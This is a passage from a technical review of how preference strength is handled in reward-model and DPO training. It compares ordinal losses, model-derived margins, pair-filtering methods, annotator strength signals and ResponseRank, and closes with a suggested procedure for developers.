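| Weight | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Soft labels | 73.8 | 59.9 |
| Symmetric ordinal regression | 78.5 | 63.8 |

Ordinal regression has the best averages, but it beat all three alternatives in only three of six combinations on RewardBench and four of six on RM-Bench. Weights were more accurate than margins in five of six combinations on RewardBench, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues used, but in only two of six on RM-Bench. The best loss seems to depend on the model, the data and the benchmark.

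Afsharrad and colleagues also measured the gap between the two rewards when a model ranked a pair backwards. On RewardBench, a model trained with the standard loss made 433 errors, with an average gap of 3.83 and some gaps reaching 20. One ordinal model made 282 errors, with an average gap of 0.50 and none above 2.5. The researchers argue that the size of these gaps matters for policy training because a confidently wrong reward can mislead a policy badly.

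The argument is reasonable, but raw score gaps aren't enough to confirm it. The penalty on the thresholds may shrink all of the ordinal model's gaps, including those on pairs it ranks correctly. Dividing any model's scores by ten would also shrink its gaps on misranked pairs, but the trained policy would be the same if $\beta$ were also divided by ten. A fairer measure would divide the gaps on misranked pairs by the typical gap on correctly ranked ones.

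The ordinal model seems to learn something about preference strength. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. When the team instead fitted thresholds to reward models it had already trained with a margin, a weight or soft labels, the best results were 16.1% and 48.7%. Those are poor baselines. In the full HelpSteer2 data, about 22% of pairs are ties and 33% are slight preferences, so if the test pairs have a similar mix, always answering "about equal" would be exactly right 22% of the time and within one level 55% of the time. The ordinal model beats that by about 8 and 17 percentage points.

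These are all tests of classification. The main experiments train no policy, so they leave open whether learned thresholds lead to better writing.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses ordered ratings differently, with a reward model that predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 9 for a single response. Training raises the probability that the preferred response scores higher than the rejected one. For example, if the preferred response is equally likely to score 7 or 8 and the rejected one is equally likely to score 6 or 7, that probability is 75%. The final reward is the average predicted score, so the gap between two responses' rewards can't exceed 8, however long training continues.

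The evaluation of this method comes closer to testing generation because it includes a form of best-of-n. On 500 role-playing questions with 5 to 10 existing responses each, the paper measured how often annotators had labelled the highest-scored response good. After training on role-play and general data, the figure was 51.2% for the standard loss, 53.4% with a margin and 54.1% for the ordinal model. Adding labels of good, normal or bad quality during training raised it to 55.8%. Without those extra labels, most of the improvement came from the margin. The main experiments don't train a policy on any of these rewards.

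### Margins from the model's own probabilities

Act-Adaptive Margin doesn't need strength ratings either. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, developed it for reward models that judge how well a chatbot plays a character, such as Doraemon or a figure from *Game of Thrones*. Their reward model keeps its ability to generate text, so it can report how likely it would be to write each response. The margin is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

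$$M = \log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - M)$$

The method assumes that a model that can play a character well will assign a higher probability to the better reply, and that the size of the difference shows how confident the model is. If the model assigns a higher probability to the rejected reply, $M$ is negative and the loss requires less separation, which limits the damage from a doubtful label. Training also includes a small amount of ordinary language modeling so that the reward model can still write in character.

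The rating-based margin in *Llama 2* always favours the response the annotator chose, whereas $M$ changes sign if the label is reversed, so it always favours the response to which the model assigns the higher probability. With $M$ held fixed, the same analysis gives an ideal gap equal to the log-odds plus $M$, so a pair that splits people 50–50 would get a gap of $M$ rather than zero. In effect, the method adds the model's own log-probability to the reward, which helps only if likely replies tend to be better. As written, the formula also sums over every word, so longer replies usually have lower probability and lose reward.

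For role-playing, this bias seems to have been useful. The team trained reward models from Qwen2.5-7B on fewer than 5,000 labelled pairs for each of two qualities. With the margin and extra language-model training, agreement with human labels rose from the standard loss's 56.5% to 68.6% for knowledge of the character, and from 55.1% to 66.4% for how engaging the character was. With the margin alone, agreement was 65.0% and 61.5%, so the margin probably accounts for more than half of both gains.

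Fang and colleagues also measured generation quality. They used each reward model to supply preferences for DPO, then scored the resulting policies on CharacterEval, a Chinese role-playing benchmark, and on their own benchmark, RoleplayEval, which uses GPT-4o as the judge.

| Policy | CharacterEval | RoleplayEval, Chinese | RoleplayEval, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before DPO | 3.25 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
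| DPO with standard reward model | 3.26 | 3.76 | 3.73 |
| DPO with Act-Adaptive Margin | 3.58 | 3.87 | 3.86 |
| Qwen2.5-32B before DPO | 3.31 | 3.95 | 3.90 |
| DPO with standard reward model | 3.51 | 3.98 | 4.04 |
| DPO with Act-Adaptive Margin | 3.73 | 4.05 | 4.08 |

The new reward model led to better policies at both sizes. On RoleplayEval, however, the smaller policy only matched its starting performance after training with the new reward model, while training with the standard one made it worse. The standard reward model also lacked the extra language-model training, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the margin from that of the extra training.

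Outside role-playing, the team tested only accuracy. They trained general reward models on 80,000 pairs using the standard loss, margins assigned by GPT-4o, or Act-Adaptive Margin, which takes its margins from the reward model itself. On RewardBench, the standard loss scored 87.4, GPT-4o's margins 88.2 and Act-Adaptive Margin 90.5. On JudgeBench, which has harder questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the scores were 66.8, 66.2 and 68.1 in the same order. GPT-4o's margins therefore helped less than the reward model's own margins on RewardBench and did not help on JudgeBench.

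In the role-playing experiments, accuracy and generation quality improved together. The standard reward models agreed with people only slightly more often than chance, so their rankings could improve a lot on pairs with both strong and weak preferences. DPO uses a reward model only to choose the preferred response in each pair. The better policies therefore show that the new reward models ranked responses more usefully, but not whether the sizes of the learned reward gaps were any better.

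## Choosing pairs and collecting strength labels

Developers can also change the training data by choosing which preference pairs to use and how often, or by asking annotators for more than a choice between two responses. Several teams reported in 2025 that DPO produced better policies from part of a dataset than from all of it, but they disagree about which part to keep.

### Near-ties and contradicted labels

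Nobody knows the true gaps, so a filter has to sort pairs by an estimate. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) compared two estimates. One was the gap between the Skywork reward model's scores for the two responses. The other was the learned gap of an implicit reward model, which they made by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. With each estimate, they picked the 2,000 pairs with the largest gaps, the 2,000 closest to zero and the 2,000 most negative, where the estimate strongly contradicts the label. They then trained a policy on each set with DPO and had GPT-4 judge the policies' answers.

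| Training pairs | Reddit summaries, win rate (%) | Anthropic dialogues (%) | UltraFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 2,000 | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Skywork: largest gaps | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Skywork: near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Skywork: most negative | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Implicit reward: largest gaps | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit reward: near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
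| Implicit reward: most negative | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| Both estimates combined | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Whole dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Near-ties were worse training data than random pairs in all six comparisons, by 3 to 10 points. Pairs with contradicted labels were worse by 15 to 57 points. A filter that keeps only large positive gaps removes both kinds of pair, so much of its benefit may come from removing contradicted labels rather than near-ties. A test that removed only the pairs with contradicted labels would show how much each matters.

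Neither estimate was reliable alone. On the summaries, the pairs with the largest implicit gaps trained a worse policy than random pairs did. The two estimates were only weakly correlated, so Deng and colleagues combined them in a method called BeeS. It converts each gap into a probability $p_i$ that the label is right, then treats the estimates as independent evidence:

$$p = \frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i + \prod_i (1-p_i)}$$

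Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 combine to 0.97, while 0.9 and 0.2 combine to only 0.69. A pair therefore ranks near the top only if neither estimate is low.

In a larger test, BeeS selected 6,000 of UltraFeedback's roughly 60,000 pairs. A Llama-3-8B policy trained on them had a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate of 19.5%, against 17.3% with the whole dataset and 12.3% with 6,000 random pairs. Across two starting models and two versions of the dataset, the gain over training on the whole dataset was 1.4 to 4.1 points. The gain was 6.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model but only 0.2 for the 14-billion-parameter version.

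### Are the harmful pairs too difficult?

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some pairs harm a model because they are too difficult for it, even if the labels are right. To measure difficulty, they split the dataset in half, train a policy on each half with DPO, and compute its loss on the other half. They do this for three random splits and average the losses. Their method, Selective DPO, then trains only on the pairs with the lowest loss, starting with the easiest. The six extra policies each train on half the data, so measuring difficulty takes about as much compute as three ordinary training runs.

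The loss on a pair, $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, falls as the learned gap $\Delta$ rises, so apart from the averaging, sorting by this loss is the same as sorting by the learned gap of a policy that hasn't seen the pair. Selective DPO therefore uses nearly the same rule as Deng and colleagues' implicit estimate, and it also removes near-ties and contradicted labels together.

Gao and colleagues trained on the easiest half of UltraFeedback and compared this with two ways of repairing labels. Label flipping reverses labels that a separate reward model, ArmoRM, identifies as wrong. Label smoothing assumes that every label has a fixed chance of being wrong, here 40%.

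| Method | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard (%) | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 18.2 | 15.9 |
| DPO with label flipping | 15.4 | 10.9 | 19.1 | 16.2 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 15.2 | 10.2 | 17.7 | 15.7 |
| Selective DPO | 27.1 | 17.0 | 24.9 | 24.1 |

The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length. The raw gains were larger, at 16.4 points for Mistral and 9.8 for Llama, and the team acknowledges that the method favours longer answers. They also chose the 50% cutoff by using ArmoRM to judge answers to the same AlpacaEval prompts, which probably inflates those results. Arena-Hard is a cleaner test, and Selective DPO gained 6.6 and 8.2 points on it. SimPO, a variant of DPO with a constant margin and a correction for length, did almost as well when trained on the full dataset (16.6% and 23.4%).

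Smoothing did little, which isn't surprising. With a 40% error rate, the loss on each pair is $-0.6\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.4\log\sigma(-\Delta)$, which is lowest when the gap $\Delta$ is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Smoothing stops gaps from growing without limit, but it sets the same target for a near-tie as for a choice between a good answer and gibberish. Smoothing weak preferences more than strong ones would avoid this.

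To test whether the difficult pairs were mislabelled, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels on the most difficult 40% of a smaller dataset. Training on those pairs still made the policies worse. Flipping a whole group of labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If 30% were wrong, flipping would leave 70% wrong. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that most of these labels are wrong, but a harmful minority could still be. The bottom 40% of Wang and colleagues' strength ranking was such a mixture, with many mislabelled pairs at the very bottom and near-ties above them.

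Deng and colleagues object that pairs with contradicted labels aren't hard to learn. In their experiments, the training loss fell about as fast on the most negative pairs as on the most positive ones. However, they trained each policy on only one kind of pair. A policy can easily learn a reversed preference if all its examples are reversed, but the same pairs may be hard to learn when they are exceptions in a larger dataset.

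The effect of model size is better evidence that the difficulty of pairs matters. With Qwen-2.5 models, Gao and colleagues estimated that training on the easiest 64% of pairs was best for a 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. If the discarded pairs were all errors, a larger model shouldn't benefit from training on more of them. The small gain from BeeS on the 14-billion-parameter model is also consistent with this, although BeeS kept the same share of pairs at every size.

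### Pairs the policy has yet to learn

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, start from a conflict in earlier advice. Some studies recommended pairs with large gaps in a separate reward model's scores, and others recommended pairs with small gaps in the policy's implicit reward. The same pair can look excellent by one rule and useless by the other. At the optimum of the KL-regularised objective the two gaps are equal, so the team scores each pair by how far the policy still has to go:

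$$\text{score} = \big|r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big| - \big|\Delta_\theta\big|$$

A pair with a reward gap of 5 and an implicit gap of 0.5 scores 4.5, the difference between the two. A pair scores 0 if both gaps are 5, because the policy has already learned the preference, or if both are 0.1, because there was little to learn. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B policies trained on the top 40% of pairs by this score did better than policies trained on the top 40% by either gap alone, or on a random 40%.

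The absolute values protect against bad labels. In one pair, the reward model favoured an incorrect answer by 6.2 while the policy favoured the correct one by 5.5. The pair would score 11.7 without absolute values, about seven times the average, but it scores 0.7 with them, below the average of 1.3. However, the formula doesn't identify which model is wrong. If the policy strongly favoured a dangerous answer and the reward model favoured the safe one, the pair would score just as low, and training would skip the most important correction.

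Huang and colleagues look for pairs with small implicit gaps, while Gao and colleagues and Deng and colleagues look for pairs with large ones. These rules may be more compatible than they seem, because the gaps come from different models. A small gap in the current policy may mean that the policy still has something to learn from the pair, whereas a small gap in a model already trained on similar pairs suggests that the label follows no pattern the model could learn. A developer could use a trained model to reject doubtful pairs, then use the current policy to find the unlearned ones among the rest, though this is only a suggestion.

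*HPS* (2025) puts more emphasis on hard comparisons. When a prompt has several rejected responses, its loss is designed to maximize the gap between the preferred response and the highest-scoring rejected one. These two responses are close in learned reward, but the rejected one may be much worse in quality, so the method doesn't necessarily concentrate on weak preferences.

### What is lost without weak pairs

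The filtering studies mostly judged policies by average win rates, which can miss some of the costs of removing every weak pair.

Near-ties can keep a reward model from relying on a false cue, such as length. Suppose the longer answer wins most strong pairs because the shorter one is a fragment. The model could then rank these pairs correctly by length alone. When two adequate answers of different lengths are nearly tied, the labels split about evenly between the longer and the shorter, which trains the model not to reward length itself. Without near-ties, the model may give unequal scores to equally good answers, and a policy will exploit the difference.

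A reward model may also estimate a small gap in quality between two answers when the true gap is large. If it gives nearly the same score to a working program and a copy with one fatal error, a filter based on its scores will discard the pair, although such pairs are the most useful for training it. Removing weak pairs probably also does more harm once a policy writes mostly good answers.

Filtering also doesn't always help. On Anthropic's dialogues, the best filtered set gave a 92.3% win rate, compared with 92.0% for the whole dataset. Gao and colleagues found that keeping only a small share of the easiest pairs hurt performance, and their results on model size suggest that a cutoff tuned on a small model would be too strict for a larger one.

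Developers can keep weak pairs but sample them less often. If they sample each pair in the weaker half a third as often as each pair in the stronger half, weak pairs make up 25% of training, the same share as under random sampling in DPO-PoP. On average, this has the same effect as multiplying the weak pairs' loss by a third, and it keeps some examples of every kind of pair.

### Asking annotators for strength

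Gaps estimated by a model include that model's errors, so some strength labels should come from people. A rating scale adds one click per pair. People repeat their "much better" choices more often than their "slightly better" ones, so the ratings carry some information, but annotators may use the scale differently from one another.

Comparing two preferences directly, as in DPO-PoP, avoids the need for a shared scale, but the annotator has to read four responses to produce one ordering. One person rating ten pairs on a three-point scale can produce up to 33 orderings, if the ratings divide evenly and the person is consistent. Chittepu and colleagues derived their labels from AI scores or from GPT-4.1-mini, so their experiments don't show how reliably people make such comparisons. Willingness-to-pay questions also give the answers a unit.

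Explicit ties record that the gap in quality is small, which an ordinary label can't do. Ties make up 26% of the annotations in MultiPref, and *ResponseRank* discards them, though it suggests using them in future. One simple way to train on a tie is to count it as half a win for each response. The loss is then $-\tfrac12\log\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\Delta)$, which is lowest when the predicted gap $\Delta$ is zero. The interface should offer "equally good" and "can't tell" as separate answers, because two medical answers may differ greatly in quality even when the annotator can't judge them.

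Several annotators can vote on the same pair, but a few votes give only a rough measure of preference strength. If 55% of people prefer one response, four independent annotators will still all agree 13% of the time. If 75% prefer it, all four will agree 32% of the time.

Response times can be recorded without extra work from annotators, and people often choose faster when one option is clearly better. But response times also depend on reading speed and text length, so a slow reader can take longer over an easy choice than a fast reader takes over a hard one.

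### How ResponseRank uses a noisy signal

*ResponseRank* uses strength signals only to order pairs within a group where the signal should mean the same thing. Suppose a quick annotator spends 10 and 20 seconds on two pairs, and a slow one spends 40 and 80. Pooling the times would mark both of the quick annotator's preferences as stronger than both of the slow one's. Comparing times only within each annotator gives two orderings and no comparison between the two people. The method has four steps:

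1. Group comparisons made under similar conditions, for example by the same annotator on texts of similar length.
2. Divide each group into small rankings without tied signals, and sort each from strongest to weakest. With response times, the fastest choice comes first.
3. Add a fixed gap of zero at the bottom of each ranking, so that every preferred response should beat its rejected one.
4. Train the reward model so that its learned gaps reproduce the ranking.

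If $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_k$ are the learned gaps in a ranking, from the strongest pair to the weakest, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{e^{\Delta_j}}{1+\sum_{i=j}^{k}e^{\Delta_i}}$$

The 1 is $e^0$, which comes from the fixed zero. Each term is the probability of picking the right pair as the strongest of those that remain. With only one pair, the formula becomes the standard loss $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, so a developer can mix in pairs without a strength signal.

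If two pairs have learned gaps of 2 and 1, the new loss is 0.72 when the larger gap belongs to the stronger preference and 1.53 when it belongs to the weaker one. The standard loss is 0.44 in both cases. When both gaps are 1, the new loss widens the stronger pair's gap with a force of 0.58 and narrows the weaker pair's gap with a force of 0.15, while DPO-PoP does not change the weaker pair's gap.

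The synthetic experiments used small networks, 50 training comparisons and 100 repetitions. Five groups of simulated annotators worked at different speeds. Their choices were error-free, drawn from the Bradley-Terry formula, or generated by drift-diffusion, a psychological model in which evidence builds up until it triggers a choice.

| Simulated choices | Standard loss, accuracy (%) | *ResponseRank*, accuracy (%) | Without grouping (%) | Standard loss, PDC | *ResponseRank*, PDC |
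|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 77.7 | 82.1 | 73.3 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Bradley-Terry | 76.9 | 80.8 | 71.0 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Drift-diffusion | 76.3 | 77.7 | 69.9 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC) measures how well the sizes of the learned gaps match the true ones. Both measures improved with grouping, but without it the method did worse than ignoring response times. (According to the paper's text, the ungrouped version scored slightly above the standard loss, but the tables don't show this.) When all the groups worked at the same speed, leaving out the grouping barely changed accuracy in two of the three settings. Shuffling the times at random lowered accuracy to between 67% and 69%, so using a bad strength signal was less accurate than using none.

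The language experiments used human preferences from MultiPref. To imitate ordinary data collection, each training run used only one of the four annotators' choices per pair. Each run also added one of several strength signals. The reward models started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the scores are averages over 30 runs.

| Strength signal | RewardBench (%) | RewardBench 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard loss) | 78.4 | 52.6 |
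| Random order | 76.3 | 47.7 |
| Response time | 74.0 | 47.2 |
| Stated strength, slight or clear | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 80.0 | 55.6 |

Response times were no better than a random order. They also included the time annotators spent rating categories and writing justifications. Within each annotator's work, time correlated with text length at 0.47 but with agreement at only −0.08. A simpler task with an immediate choice might give more useful times.

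Using stated preference strength raised the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.6 points, well within the margin of error. The rating scale had only two levels, and slight preferences outnumbered clear ones, so a third of the comparisons could not be paired with one that had a different rating. A scale with more levels would leave fewer comparisons unpaired.

With annotator agreement as a training signal, the reward model matched the standard loss's RewardBench 2 score using about 30% fewer pairs. But each pair needed four annotations, so reaching that score took about 2.8 times as many labels. Agreement is a good use of votes a developer already has. If the budget is fixed, labelling more pairs once each may be better, at least by this measure.

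The form of the loss also mattered. Feeding the agreement scores into the standard loss as soft labels raised the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.5 points, compared with 3.0 for the rankings. Longer rankings helped when the signal was clean but were more sensitive to noise. After the experimenters shuffled half of the strength values, rankings of up to five pairs did worse than the standard loss, while rankings of two were much less affected.

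The control experiments did train policies, but they took strength information from the simulator's true rewards, so they don't test noisy human signals. In a task with a running robot, both reward models ranked more than 99% of held-out pairs correctly, and the average final return was 5,345 with *ResponseRank* and 5,084 with the standard loss. A walking robot did slightly worse with *ResponseRank* (2,364 against 2,532), and much worse when the experimenters added the most noise (1,637 against 2,392). A swimming robot reached 168 with *ResponseRank* and 21 with the standard loss, but the 168 had a standard deviation of 145 over five runs. The results lean towards *ResponseRank*, but they are too variable to show how much it would help, and the paper leaves tests on language policies to future work.

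### A procedure for developers

No experiment has tested all of the following steps together, and the evidence for them is uneven.

1. **Label a small sample for strength.** Sample pairs from the current policy and have several people rate each one, with separate options for "equally good" and "can't tell". With 400 pairs in each of three strength bands, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about four points. Meta collected ratings like these for every pair in *Llama 2*. Using a small sample instead is an inference from the cost of strength labels.

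2. **Check accuracy by band.** Compute lost reward too, if the ratings can support it. This step is an inference, since researchers have yet to show that accuracy on strong pairs predicts a policy's quality better than overall accuracy does.

3. **Repair contradicted labels before removing near-ties.** Look for pairs where two unrelated reward models both strongly contradict the label, and have someone check them. Deng and colleagues tested the harm from such pairs directly, and Wang and colleagues tested the benefit of flipping them. Doing this first, so that weak pairs don't get the blame for bad labels, is an inference.

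4. **Choose the sampling mix by experiment.** Train one policy with the weaker half of the pairs supplying 50% of the examples, another with 25% and another with 10%, using the same number of updates. Researchers have tested hard cutoffs and the two DPO-PoP samplers, but not a graded mix that changes nothing else. The best mix probably depends on the size of the model, so a developer should repeat the test when moving to a larger one.

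5. **Refresh the data with on-policy pairs.** Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds, generating new pairs for 20,000 prompts each time. Keeping only the best 5,000 pairs per round raised the final length-corrected win rate from 44.5% to 48.5%. This supports filtering new pairs as well as old ones. Increasing the share of weak pairs between good answers as the policy improves is still an inference.

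6. **Select by generation quality.** Hong and colleagues' robot experiments showed how much return a developer can lose by choosing settings for accuracy. For language, compare the policies' answers directly, with judges unrelated to the training labels, and control for length. In Deng and colleagues' unfiltered runs from the Llama-3-8B base model, answers grew by 83% between the first round and the third, so raw win rates alone would be hard to trust. The final comparison should also use prompts that played no part in choosing the filter or the mix.
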